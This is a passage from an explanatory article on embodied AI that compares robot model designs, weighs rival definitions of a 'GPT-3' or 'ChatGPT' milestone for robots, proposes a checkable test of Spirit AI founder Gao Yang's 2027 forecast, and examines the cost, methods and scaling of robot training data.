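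A separate planner has advantages too. Developers can replace it with a stronger one without retraining the controller. A large planner can also take several seconds over a difficult decision while a small, fast controller keeps the arm steady. The planner writes its steps in words, so an engineer can read them and tell whether the robot misunderstood the request or missed its grip.

Physical Intelligence's model has some of the benefits of both designs. It uses one network in two stages, which Black and colleagues write as:

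p(a, s | o, l) = p(a | o, s) × p(s | o, l)

The *s* stands for the next step, in words. Told to place the dishes in the sink, the model may first generate "put cup in the sink" and then a movement for that step. The movement depends on this phrase instead of the original request, so a wrong phrase produces a wrong movement even if the robot grips well. To improve the phrases, experts guided robots through household tasks one verbal command at a time, and the model learned to imitate their choices. The model updates the phrase less often than the movement, much as a separate planner would.

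This makes the distinction between one model and two less clear. Spirit AI's arguments against long chains of modules are plausible, but they are weaker against a system like this one, which keeps the images available at both stages.

### Predicting the scene as well as the movement

World-action models, which predict future images as well as movements, pose a bigger challenge to the VLA. Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at the chip company Nvidia, has declared VLAs dead and world-action models their successors, according to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Nvidia's own DreamZero as a world-action model.

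When someone asks a robot to put a cup in the sink, a world-action model can generate a short video of the cup going there, along with the robot movements that would make it happen. Some designs predict the images first and then work out which movement leads from one image to the next, a step called inverse dynamics.

Such a model is attractive mainly because it can learn from ordinary video. A video of someone washing up contains no record of joint angles, so a plain VLA has no actions to imitate. A model that predicts images can still learn from it that cups tip over, water runs downwards and drawers slide. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that pretraining on egocentric (first-person) video improved a robot's performance in unfamiliar conditions. Prediction may also help the robot avoid mistakes, because the software can compare an action's likely results with the goal before the arm moves.

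The case for VLAs is partly practical. Generating video takes a lot of calculation, and a robot needs its next movement within a fraction of a second. Most of the image also doesn't matter to the task. The pattern on the kitchen tiles, for example, is hard to draw but doesn't affect how to hold a cup. A video can also look convincing but be physically wrong. If it shows the cup passing through the edge of the sink, a robot that follows it will fail.

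Several recent models keep the VLA and add prediction to its training. Wu and colleagues, at Robbyant, train their VLA to predict what the future scene will contain and how far away its surfaces will be, rather than every pixel. *InternVLA-A1.5 · VLA Action Explorer* describes a model that uses a video-prediction branch during training but not when the robot runs. Both designs are meant to teach the network how scenes change without making the robot generate a video every time it moves.

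Unitree has also combined the two ideas, a month after its founder said world models were its top priority. Its UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, which 智东西 covered in September 2026, is a single model with six billion parameters (weights) that predicts both future changes and actions.

Fan's verdict on VLAs looks premature because many of the newest systems combine VLAs with world models. In June 2026, Spirit v1.6 ranked above DreamZero on RoboArena, a leaderboard for robot brains, according to eWeek's *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking*. But v1.6 includes a world model as well as a VLA, and the two companies trained on different data, so the ranking doesn't show which design is better.

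## What would count as a GPT-3 milestone for robots?

A leaderboard can rank robot brains, but judging whether one has reached the GPT-3 milestone requires a definition of that milestone. Gao Yang defined it in a single sentence, and the best guide to what he meant is GPT-3, the language model he named it after.

### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using roughly 300 billion tokens of text. Before GPT-3, developers usually had to train a model further on thousands of examples of one task, such as answering questions, to make it do that task well. A GPT-3 user could type a description of the task, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model would attempt it without any change to its weights.

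The results were uneven. When OpenAI's researchers included worked examples, GPT-3 got two-digit additions right almost every time, three-digit additions 80% of the time and five-digit additions only 9% of the time. Without examples, its score on two-digit additions fell to 77%. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. But it was new for a single model to make a fair attempt at so many tasks without being specifically trained for them.

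Most robots are still roughly where language models were before GPT-3. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, admitted that his engineers have to retrain the company's robots for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’*). A robot at GPT-3's level would try a new job after a person described it, or perhaps demonstrated it once or twice. It would do some jobs well and fail at others that look no harder to a human.

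### Thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025), thirty months after GPT-3. It ran on a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series that OpenAI (2022) had given extra training in conversation. Human trainers first wrote sample dialogues for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers, and reinforcement learning steered the model towards the kind they preferred.

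This training matters because the original GPT-3 only continued text. Given a request, it might carry it out or add more requests like it. OpenAI had already used similar training to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions (AIwire, 2022). So Gao is promising more than GPT-3 offered in one respect, since his robot will act on spoken requests. That is a smaller step for a robot brain than it was for GPT-3, because developers train VLAs on movements paired with instructions from the start.

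News reports of Gao's forecast treated the two models as one. The earlier Reuters article, *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*, wrongly states that GPT-3 "powered ChatGPT", and International Business Times put a "ChatGPT moment" in its headline. The confusion is understandable, because even in 2022 VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* counted a GPT-3.5 model as part of the "GPT-3 family". But the difference matters a lot for the forecast, because if robots follow a similar course, a GPT-3 milestone in mid-2027 would put their ChatGPT moment around the end of 2029.

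Gao's other remarks fit this slower reading. In his 2025 interview, which KrASIA published in English, the interviewer asked about his prediction that robots would reach a "GPT-3.5-like phase" in four years, around 2029. Gao said that robots would then succeed 70–80% of the time at almost anything a person asked, even fetching a water bottle from outside the house. If that describes GPT-3.5, the GPT-3 milestone two years earlier must require something less. In the later version of the Reuters article, he also anticipated a "mature, autonomous 'GPT-4.0' era", which implies that robot brains at the GPT-3 stage will be neither mature nor autonomous. Gao may have revised the 2029 date in the year between the two interviews, but it would still be odd for him to use "GPT-3" for a level as high as the one he had called "GPT-3.5".

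He isn't the only person in China to measure robots this way. The Paper's *采集数据,落地场景,具身智能行业何时迈向“GPT-3”时代?* describes embodied AI as crossing from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But most of his competitors talk about a ChatGPT moment, which they define with numbers.

### Eighty per cent of what?

The best-known definition is Wang Xingxing's. In November 2025 he said the ChatGPT moment would come when a humanoid could carry out about 80% of the tasks people gave it, by voice or in writing, in an unfamiliar place (City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* reported the speech). The unfamiliar place is important because it stops a company from passing with a robot trained for one particular setting. Wang has explained that, with enough data collection and special training, many models succeed nearly 100% of the time in a fixed setting but do much worse when somebody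 changes the objects or the room.

Wang's wording has shifted. 纯钧 (2025), in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来*, reports a "double 80%", meaning an 80% success rate in 80% of unfamiliar environments. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026) adds that the robot must not have been trained for the particular scene. By August 2026 Wang was talking about 80% of everyday tasks in *any* unfamiliar environment or home, according to 吴, 路 and colleagues (2026) in *2026世界机器人大会 专题*, a Chinese newspaper's report on that month's World Robot Conference.

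These versions can give different results. A robot that succeeded at 80% of tasks in four homes out of five and at none in the fifth would pass the double 80% test, with an overall average of 64%. A robot that succeeded at 79% in every home would fail, although most people would rather own the second robot. Both robots would fail the August version.

"80% of tasks" is also ambiguous. It could describe a robot that always succeeds at 80 jobs out of 100 and always fails at the other 20, or one that has an 80% chance of succeeding at each job. The first robot is much easier to use, because its owner soon learns which jobs it can't do.

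Wang He, who founded the Beijing robot company Galbot, set two conditions at the same conference. A robot should succeed 70–80% of the time, without specific training, at tasks that people can do without special training. Ordinary users should also be able to cheaply teach it to do their own jobs reliably. KrASIA's *What, exactly, should count as the “ChatGPT moment” for embodied intelligence?* (2026) argues that the second condition may matter just as much. A customer whose robot can do most of a job may still have to hire engineers to record movements, label them and correct the robot's mistakes, which a small shop can't afford. Galbot proposes that the user wear a camera while doing the job so that the model can learn from the video. The condition is sensible, but Wang He presented this method in the same speech, so his definition favours what his company is working on.

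Gao Jiyang, who founded another robot company, 星海图 (Galaxea), compares generalization to the cost of training a new employee. He estimates that a robot currently needs about ten hours of post-training (further training for a particular job) to learn one long task, and the industry hopes to cut this to one hour in 2027. For a hotel with 50 such tasks, that would reduce the total from 500 hours to 50. This measure is close to what a business pays for, and it avoids arguments about where to set a threshold. However, it is a weaker test of whether a robot would understand a request that nobody had prepared it for, which is the ability Gao Yang was forecasting.

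The Next Web asked whether Wang Xingxing and Wang He chose similar percentages because engineers agree or because the phrase has become a talking point. A third founder, Gao Yang, gives 70–80% for the GPT-3.5 phase, which is in the same range. Wang Xingxing has said he doesn't want 100% because he thinks a robot can prove that it is general without being perfect, but nobody has given an obvious reason for choosing 80% over 60% or 90%.

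### Crumpling the shirt

Gao Yang told 36Kr that one way to test a company's claim that its robot folds clothes is to crumple a shirt into a ball, throw it on the table and see whether the robot can still fold it, then try trousers or a jacket. He also recommends watching whether the robot moves smoothly, since jerky movement often means that its perception and control are poorly coordinated.

This is good advice for a visitor at a trade show. Crumpling the shirt exposes a robot that has only memorized a sequence of movements, and changing the garment tests whether it has learned to fold clothes in general or only that shirt. But one attempt is a poor measure of reliability. A robot that can fold half of all garments will look perfect to half the people who try it once. If each visitor hands it three different garments, it will fold all three for only one visitor in eight, while a robot with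 a 90% success rate will succeed for nearly three in four.

Gao added that robots are too complex to assess with a checklist and that people have to interact with them directly. He is right about a fixed list, because developers would train for whatever was on it. But testers can interact with a robot directly and still record how often it succeeds, even if they make up the requests on the day and crumple whatever objects they like.

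### A robot that succeeds half the time

A hypothetical robot shows how much the definitions differ. It tries every ordinary request in any building and completes half of them. Most of its failures are sensible, such as going to the right cup and dropping it.

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Yang's GPT-3 milestone | A reasonable attempt at spoken requests | Passes |
| Reuters's paraphrase of that milestone | Completing "most general-purpose tasks" | Just fails |
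| Gao Yang's GPT-3.5 phase | 70–80% success at almost anything | Fails |
| Wang Xingxing's ChatGPT moment | About 80% of tasks in unfamiliar places | Fails |
| Wang He's ChatGPT moment | 70–80% success without specific training, and cheap teaching by users | Fails the first condition |
| Gao Jiyang's training cost | Few hours of post-training for each new task | Unknown |
| The crumpled shirt | Folding it while a visitor watches | Passes about half the time |

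So if Gao Yang announced in July 2027 that this robot had reached the milestone, and Wang Xingxing replied that the breakthrough was still to come, both could be correct.

How much training the robot needs is unknown, because a success rate doesn't show how quickly a robot improves. If an hour of practice in a hotel raised its success rate to 99% on the hotel's own tasks, it would be a very good product, even though it fails Wang Xingxing's test on the day it arrives. The hotel would probably return a robot that needed weeks of practice.

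The result also depends on how many attempts the robot gets, which none of the definitions specifies. If the robot has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, and a failure does no damage, it will complete 75% of tasks within two attempts and 87.5% within three, which is enough to pass Wang Xingxing's test. But if it always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the other half, it will stay at 50% however often it tries.

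### A version to check in July 2027

Gao gave no numbers, so a checkable version of his forecast has to add them. A version close to his words would be that by 30 June 2027, at least one robot brain can make a reasonable attempt at 160 of 200 spoken requests, and complete at least 60 of them, in places it has never seen. The test would have the following conditions.

- Tasks: 200 different everyday requests, such as wiping a table or putting the dirty cups in the sink. People outside the company write them after the developers have stopped changing the model. An adult without special training could do each one within five minutes, and none requires more reach or strength than the robot has.
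- Places: ten furnished homes, offices and shops where nobody has recorded training data for the model, with 20 requests in each.
- Attempts: one for each request, with a limit of 15 minutes. The robot may correct its own mistakes within that time.
- Permitted help: the person may rephrase the request once and answer the robot's questions. Nobody may steer the robot, retrain it or move objects for it.
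- Threshold: 160 reasonable attempts (80%), including at least 60 completed tasks (30%).

Three judges with no stake in the company would watch the recordings. An attempt would count as reasonable if at least two judges agreed that the robot went for the right objects and took steps that could have completed the task. Picking up the right dirty cup and dropping it would count, but standing still or washing a clean cup would not.

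Gao promised only attempts, so the minimum of 60 completed tasks is an addition. Without it, a robot that reached for the right thing but fumbled every time would pass, even though GPT-3 got a good deal right. The minimum is deliberately low. The imagined robot would complete about 100 tasks, and would pass if at least 60 of its 100 failures were reasonable attempts.

The test can include homes, even though Gao expects robots to take at least eight years to reach them. His description of the milestone doesn't exclude any kind of place, and attempting a few chores under supervision is much easier for a robot than being worth buying. The testers could publish the results for homes separately, so that readers who disagree can leave them out.

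With 200 requests, a robot whose true rate of reasonable attempts is exactly 80% would usually score between about 149 and 171 because of chance, so a score of 155 would leave it unclear whether the true rate is above or below 80%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because a robot that copes badly with the lighting in one kitchen may fail at several requests there. The test uses ten places to limit the effect of any one of them.

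The same trial could also test the stronger claims. More than 100 completed tasks would support Reuters's paraphrase, 140 would reach the bottom of Wang He's range, and 160 would meet Wang Xingxing's 80%. Wang Xingxing now thinks 80% is possible within one or two years, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*.

If a company's model is open, as some of Spirit AI's are, outsiders with a suitable robot could run the trial without the company's permission. They would need its cooperation to test a closed model. If nobody has run a similar trial by July 2027, the forecast will be unconfirmed, even if a company has released a video of its robot doing tasks the company chose.

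## Why is training data the bottleneck?

GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. Robot brains learn from recordings of physical action, and hardly any of these existed until companies began paying people to make them. Gao Yang and others who call data the bottleneck reason roughly like this:

1. Language models learned from text that already existed.
2. No comparable store of recorded physical action exists.
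3. Companies therefore have to make the recordings, and every hour costs money.
4. A robot brain needs a huge number of hours before it can handle requests and places that nobody prepared it for.

If all of this is true, robot brains can improve only as fast as companies can afford to record people and robots at work.

Some recordings of physical action do exist, but they are of limited use for training robots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that thousands of factory robots work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and a welding robot mostly repeats one movement. He also discusses YouTube, which holds about 35,000 years of video. Much of it shows people doing tasks such as cooking or folding laundry, but it is very hard to work out from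 a flat image exactly how the fingers moved. Developers of driverless cars had an easier start because they could record customers driving. Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) puts the world's stock of high-quality robot data at about 500,000 hours in early 2026, compared with the 10 million hours the industry thinks it needs.

The 10 million figure is the weakest part of the argument because nobody has rigorously derived it. Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026) describes such targets as industry judgement and notes that developers don't yet agree on which data is most useful. A VLA also starts from a vision-language model that has already learned from the web what a cup looks like, so the recordings mainly have to teach it how to move.

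### Four ways to make the data

The most direct way to collect training data is teleoperation. At a trade show in Fuzhou, a worker in a virtual reality headset taught a robot to pick up a paper cup (China Daily, 2026). The robot's maker is planning a data centre where cameras and sensors will record every joint movement and pressure point. This data suits the robot well because it comes from the robot's own movements. But every operator needs a robot, and it is hard to take one into hundreds of people's kitchens. The work can also be wasteful. An executive at JD.com's technology arm recalled that a year earlier, eight hours of teleoperation had yielded one hour of usable data.

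UMI data is collected without a robot. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, designed a hand-held gripper with a trigger and a camera, using $371 of parts and accessories. Software works out the gripper's position and angle from the video and the camera's motion sensor, and markers on the fingers show how far open they are. A robot with the same gripper and camera then gets almost the same view as the person did. The recording contains no robot joint angles, though, and a person can make movements that a particular robot arm can't, so Chi and colleagues filtered those out. Their tracking was off by 6 millimetres on average, which is accurate enough for handling a cup but probably not a small plug.

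People record egocentric video by wearing a camera while they use their own hands, and some can do it during their normal work. In a village in Henan province, women wear recording devices on their heads while they shell and bag peanuts, for 80 yuan per eight-hour day, according to 钛媒体's *农村大妈给机器人当“导师”* (2026). Demand is growing fast. 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* reports that the American supplier Maxinsights went from $1 million to $250 million in annualized revenue within a year. But to use the video, software has to estimate the hand movements from the images, and then somebody has to translate the movements of five fingers into those of a robot's gripper.

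In a simulation, a virtual robot practises on virtual objects. The software tracks every position, contact and force exactly, and it can put a cup back on the table instantly. However, a virtual cup may not slip the way a real one does.

| Method | What it records | What it lacks | Cups placed per hour | Rough price per hour, China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's view and joint movements, sometimes forces | Variety of places | 35 | 1,000 yuan |
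| UMI data | The gripper's view, position and opening | Robot joint angles, usually forces | 111 | 400–650 yuan |
| Egocentric video | The person's view of hands and objects | Exact movements, forces, touch | about 230 (bare hands) | 300 yuan |
| Simulation | Everything in the virtual scene | Accurate friction and bending | Limited by computing power | No standard price |

The speeds come from a test in which Chi and colleagues gave an operator 15 minutes with each method to turn espresso cups and place them on saucers. The test probably overstates the hand-held gripper's advantage, because the teleoperator had to use a space mouse, a rather awkward desktop controller. In a later test in *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), operators steered the robot by moving a small replica of its arm. They averaged 7.1 successful demonstrations in ten minutes this way and 13.8 with the UMI gripper,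 so the gripper was about twice as fast, rather than three times.

A teleoperated demonstration can also be more useful for training than a hand-held one. Shen and colleagues trained a VLA on four tasks, including washing a dish and moving fragile crisps, with 25 demonstrations per task. It succeeded 70.5% of the time with teleoperated demonstrations and 42.0% with hand-held ones. Using 100 hand-held demonstrations raised the success rate to 78.4%, which suggests that it takes about 75 to 80 of them to match 25 teleoperated ones. With the team's own device, which worked in both modes, recording those 75 to 80 by hand would take about 43 minutes, while recording the 25 by teleoperation would take about 30. Teleoperation, supposedly the slower method, may therefore be quicker for teaching one robot a few known tasks. The test involved only three operators, so the ratio could easily be different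 elsewhere.

Hand-held grippers are more useful for recording in many different places. Three of Chi's demonstrators recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor spots in 12 person-hours, which would have been impossible with a robot arm to carry around. Developers can combine the two methods. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of UMI data, and its post-training data included 7,200 hours that the company recorded with robots in real homes.

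### What a million hours costs

At these prices, a million hours would cost 1 billion yuan (about $145 million) by teleoperation, 400–650 million yuan with hand-held grippers, or 300 million yuan as egocentric video. A mixture of UMI and robot data in Xiaomi's proportions would cost roughly 440–670 million yuan. Spirit AI has raised the equivalent of about 4.6 billion yuan, so it could afford a million hours by any of these methods, though teleoperation would use more than a fifth of the money.

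Ten million hours of teleoperation would cost 10 billion yuan, over twice what Spirit AI has raised, and even egocentric video would cost 3 billion. Yao Maoqing of Agibot, who also runs its data subsidiary Maniformer, thinks robots will eventually need tens or hundreds of millions of hours of data. A hundred million hours of egocentric video would cost 30 billion yuan, about a third of what all Chinese embodied AI companies raised in the first half of 2026, by the higher of the two counts.

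Wages make up less than half of the price of training data. The Henan villagers earn 10 yuan an hour, and 东方财富网's *时薪45元 “数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (2026) reports an hourly rate of 45 yuan for casual data workers. Li Yi, founder of the Chinese company 五一视界, estimates that recording hardware accounts for 15% of a year's costs, and workers and sites for another 35–40%. The remaining 45–50% goes on processing, such as cleaning and labelling, according to 每经网's *数采行业竞争升温* (2026). His company sells hardware and processing, and hopes to win customers by making the processing cheaper. Still, if he is roughly right, better software for checking and labelling would reduce the price more than lower wages.

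Spirit AI claims to have gone much further already, saying in its February funding announcement that its wearable devices had cut the cost of data by 90% compared with teleoperation (Spirit AI, 2026). If teleoperation costs 1,000 yuan an hour, Spirit AI's data would cost 100 yuan an hour, or 100 million yuan for a million hours. This is far below the market price of UMI data. The company gave no breakdown, and its figure may leave out some of the processing costs and the profit margin that a buyer would pay.

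### Did Spirit AI reach its target?

In the same announcement, Spirit AI said it had collected over 200,000 hours of interaction data and planned to exceed 1 million by the end of 2026. It relies mostly on roughly 1,000 contractors, whose equipment includes uDAS, a hand-held recorder that Spirit AI developed. 新浪科技 reports that uDAS measures position to within 1 millimetre, and that a Moz1 can replay the recorded movements with an error of less than 2 millimetres. Software then checks for dropped frames, drifting positions and impossible movements, and a vision-language model flags recordings that don't match their instructions. After people check the results again, 95% of the data passes.

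Sources differ on how much training data Spirit AI has. Gasgoo reported in June that the company had only just passed 100,000 hours of real-world data by the first quarter of 2026, half of what Spirit AI had claimed in February. The company's figure may include recordings that Gasgoo didn't count, such as ordinary human video.

The target was feasible in theory, but reaching it depends heavily on how much of the recording is usable. Spirit AI had 200,000 hours in late February and needed to add 800,000 in about 44 weeks to reach a million by 31 December. With 1,000 contractors, each would have to produce about 18 usable hours a week, a bit less than half of a 40-hour week. If they recorded 40 hours a week but only one hour in eight were usable, as in JD.com's early teleoperation, they would add about 220,000 hours and finish the year at around 420,000.

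Spirit AI had apparently not announced reaching a million hours by 8 December 2026, when it released Spirit v1.8 with results from pretraining on up to 100,000 hours. The company could still meet the target, because it may own far more data than it used in that experiment. According to 第一财经's *千寻智能全球开源新一代具身基础模型Spirit v1.8* (2026), the new model is meant to address "data bloat", in which companies pile up recordings without a matching gain in ability. So the company now seems to focus less on the number of hours and more on what a model learns from each one.

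Maniformer, a rival, reached a million hours first, by its own count. On 31 August, six months after the company was founded, it released a dataset of that size recorded without robots. Yao expects it to have 10 million hours by the end of the year, and a model trained on them to come close to the level of GPT-3.5. Maniformer had built 20,000 recording devices by the release, so each would have to produce about 3.7 usable hours a day for the rest of the year, which is ambitious but not absurd. Riemann Dynamics (黎曼动力), a smaller Chinese developer, also wants a million hours by the end of 2026, according to 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026). For comparison, Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on just over 10,000 hours of robot data, and Nvidia has disclosed about 40,000 hours of all kinds for GR00T 1.7.

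These totals are hard to compare because companies count hours differently. In December, 每经网 cited an estimate of several hundred thousand to one million hours of usable high-quality data worldwide. Maniformer's million hours alone would match or exceed that estimate if they all qualified. The amount of work in an hour also varies. 21世纪经济报道's *机器人背后的人* (2026) describes a collector at a Maniformer facility who must assemble toy blocks at half his normal speed, so an hour of his recordings contains about half an hour of ordinary work.

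The collector's skill matters too. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 novices, some of whom learned to give demonstrations that a robot can easily copy. On a block-handling task, robots taught by the trained novices had a success rate 63 percentage points higher than robots taught by the others. A company could therefore improve its data considerably without recording more.

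### How large is the gap?

A million hours of recordings is 3.6 billion seconds. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so each second would have to provide about 83 useful tokens to match that amount.

Robot recordings contain more than enough raw numbers. Robbyant's format for the Moz1's positions records 480 numbers a second, not counting images. But during a slow reach for a cup, each position is almost the same as the one before, so the model learns very little from most of these numbers. Words are much harder to predict from the words before them. If a second of action were worth only as much as a second of ordinary speech, or about three tokens, a million hours would equal roughly 4% of GPT-3's training data. Nobody knows the right conversion, and it could differ by a factor of ten or more between folding towels and wiping a table.

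Gao Jiyang of Galaxea made his own estimate from the training data of GPT models, and expects a breakthrough at between 1 million and 10 million hours of data. If he had GPT-3 in mind, this implies 83 useful tokens per second at the low end of the range and 8 at the high end. He also notes that a person spends about 100,000 waking hours in the physical world by the age of 18, so a million hours is about ten childhoods. Children learn to use their hands with much less data than robot companies want, but they can feel what they touch and practise on their own, which a model that only imitates recordings can't do.

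Goldberg's estimate is far larger. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years, or nearly 880 million hours, to read or view the data used to train a modern vision-language model. In August 2025 he estimated that the largest robot dataset contained about one year of data, and concluded that a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years at the current rate of collection.

Goldberg's figure is a poor guide to Gao Yang's forecast because it describes recent models, while the forecast's milestone is named after GPT-3. Reading GPT-3's training text at 240 words a minute without a break would take about 1,800 years, or 16 million hours. Goldberg's method therefore gives a gap for GPT-3 that is more than 50 times smaller than his figure and not far from the industry's 10 million hours. He might well answer that reading time is the wrong measure. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid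 robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he argued that robots will need much more data than language models because their task is more complex.

Data collection has also sped up enormously since Goldberg wrote. Maniformer's million hours equals 114 years. But Goldberg insists on video combined with a robot's motion commands, which recordings made without a robot lack. Robot data is growing much more slowly. The Beijing humanoid centre's training base, with more than 150 robots, has delivered nearly 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026). The remaining gap therefore depends largely on whether hand-held and egocentric data can replace most of the robot data. *FOMI*'s results suggest that hand-held data can, though it is less useful than the same amount of robot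 data.

### Simulation and the problem of cables

If simulation worked well enough, companies could generate most of the missing data on computers. Many of Spirit AI's competitors use it to save money, but Spirit AI relies overwhelmingly on real recordings. Gao told Reuters that simulators cope well with rigid objects but struggle with flexible ones such as electric cables. This matters to Spirit AI because its robots handle flexible wiring at CATL. In 金融界's *千寻智能韩峰涛谈具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026), Han Fengtao also thinks simulators inaccurately reproduce how hard to grip and how to react when something slips.

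Goldberg agrees with them about handling objects, but not about running or backflips, for which simulation works well. When a gripper touches an object, the result depends on tiny irregularities in the surfaces and on how the materials deform, both of which are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Recent results weaken Gao's example. Seven weeks before his interview, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented robots that handled cables after training entirely in simulation. One used two arms to route a power cord around a refrigerator. Another slid cables into place, plugged them in and unplugged them. Each worked for an hour without human help. World Labs, an American company led by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, first records the real robot, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. It rebuilds them in simulation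 and checks the match by running the same movements there and in reality. It then varies the lighting, the clutter, the positions of the objects and the physics to create thousands of versions for the robot to practise on.

Working with a cable for an hour without help is impressive, but World Labs gave no success rates for these tasks, and a robot can miss the socket three times before finding it and still need no help. The robot trained on no real data, but people had to record the real scene and demonstrate the job before the simulation could be built. That effort is worthwhile for a factory that wants one job done thousands of times. To reach the GPT-3 milestone this way, a company would need to simulate a vast range of ordinary tasks, and World Labs hasn't shown that it can build those simulations cheaply. Gao's statement now looks too sweeping about cables, but his choice of real data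 for general training is still reasonable.

Simulation may help sooner with testing. World Labs tested successive versions of a model that passes a cube from one robot arm to the other, running 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each version. Versions that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. A company could therefore use simulation to discard weak models early and test only the promising ones on real robots.

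### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks thinks the industry is collecting the wrong kind of data. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025), and video doesn't record what they sense. Yet the American companies Figure and Tesla both plan to train humanoids mainly on video of people at work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that more video won't make up for the missing touch data.

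Brooks bases this on how earlier AI systems succeeded. In speech recognition, engineers first split the sound into frequency bands, using decades of telephone research on what listeners need to hear, although people often describe the result as a triumph of learning from raw data. Image recognition also relied on a network structure that engineers had designed for pictures. In his view, learning worked in these cases because people had already chosen the right signals and prepared them suitably. Most companies haven't begun to record touch signals.

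Brooks also endorses his colleague Benjie Holson's list of faults in current demonstrations. Operators can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists or control its fingers finely, the robot has no sense of touch, and its movements are accurate only to about 1–3 centimetres. If Spirit AI's measurements are right, the accuracy figure is already out of date. The other faults still apply to much of the data companies now collect.

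How much this matters depends on the task. Holson himself says that robots can fold towels without touch, since a camera can see whether the grip is good. Shen and colleagues tested more delicate jobs, including handling fragile crisps. Their device lets the person feel the force of the grip but doesn't record it, and the robot still succeeded in nearly four attempts out of five. The person's sense of touch had shaped the movements the robot copied, so the robot could benefit from it indirectly. This won't work as well when the right movement depends on something the camera can't see, such as whether a thread has caught. Gao told Reuters that robots still have trouble unscrewing bottle caps, a job to which Brooks's argument applies.

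Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. But his argument doesn't depend on that, and it seems right for finely controlled handwork. It is a weaker objection to reaching the GPT-3 milestone, because a robot that goes to the right bottle and fumbles with the cap has still made a reasonable attempt.

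### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He thinks the quickest way to get the data is to put less general robots to work now. Engineers would combine AI with conventional methods, such as geometric calculations of how an arm should reach a point, to make a robot reliable enough for customers to buy. The robot would then record data while customers used it, which would help it learn related jobs.

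Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort parcels. They drop one a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Over four years they have sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, or about 193,000 hours. That is nearly as much as Spirit AI said it had in February, and customers were paying for the work. Goldberg is recommending his own company's strategy, but the figures show that the strategy can produce data on a large scale.

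Its weakness is a lack of variety. A parcel-sorting robot handles many different parcels but does much the same thing with each, so its data would do little to teach a robot to load a dishwasher. Goldberg expects such robots to expand gradually into related skills, as Ambi's did from sorting parcels to stacking them. This is a sensible route to useful machines, but probably too slow to produce a robot that attempts almost any request by mid-2027.

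Han says that work for customers such as CATL and JD.com gives Spirit AI data from real operations, which it uses to improve its model. If 50 of its robots each worked 16 hours a day, they would record about 290,000 hours in a year. Most of those hours would show the same few jobs, so Spirit AI will still need its contractors to record other jobs for at least the next year.

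## Does more data, and messier data, make robots better?

Spirit AI's million hours of recordings will be worth the money only if they make its robots better at their jobs. Gao Yang was studying this question before the company had a robot to sell, and co-wrote *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The paper found that a robot works better in unfamiliar places as the number of places in its training data grows, while extra repetitions in the same place soon stop helping. Spirit AI's preference for "dirty data", its name for varied, unscripted recordings, probably comes from that result. Gao made a stronger claim when Spirit AI announced its new funding in February 2026: "Dirty data is the key to scaling VLA models."

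### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's performance and its size, its training data or the computation behind it. In the 2024 study it takes this form:

gap = β × N^(−α)

The gap is the distance from a perfect score of 1, and *N* is the number of training places, each with its own object. *β* and *α* come from fitting a curve to the results. *β* sets the curve's height, and *α* sets how fast the gap shrinks as *N* grows.

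One of the tasks was to pick up a computer mouse and put it on its mat. The fit gave *β* = 1.263 and *α* = 0.683, so the formula predicts a gap of 0.31 with 8 places, 0.19 with 16 and 0.12 with 32. Each doubling of the number of places cuts the gap by about 38%, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 29 times as many places. Gao and his co-authors calculated that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, but did not test this.

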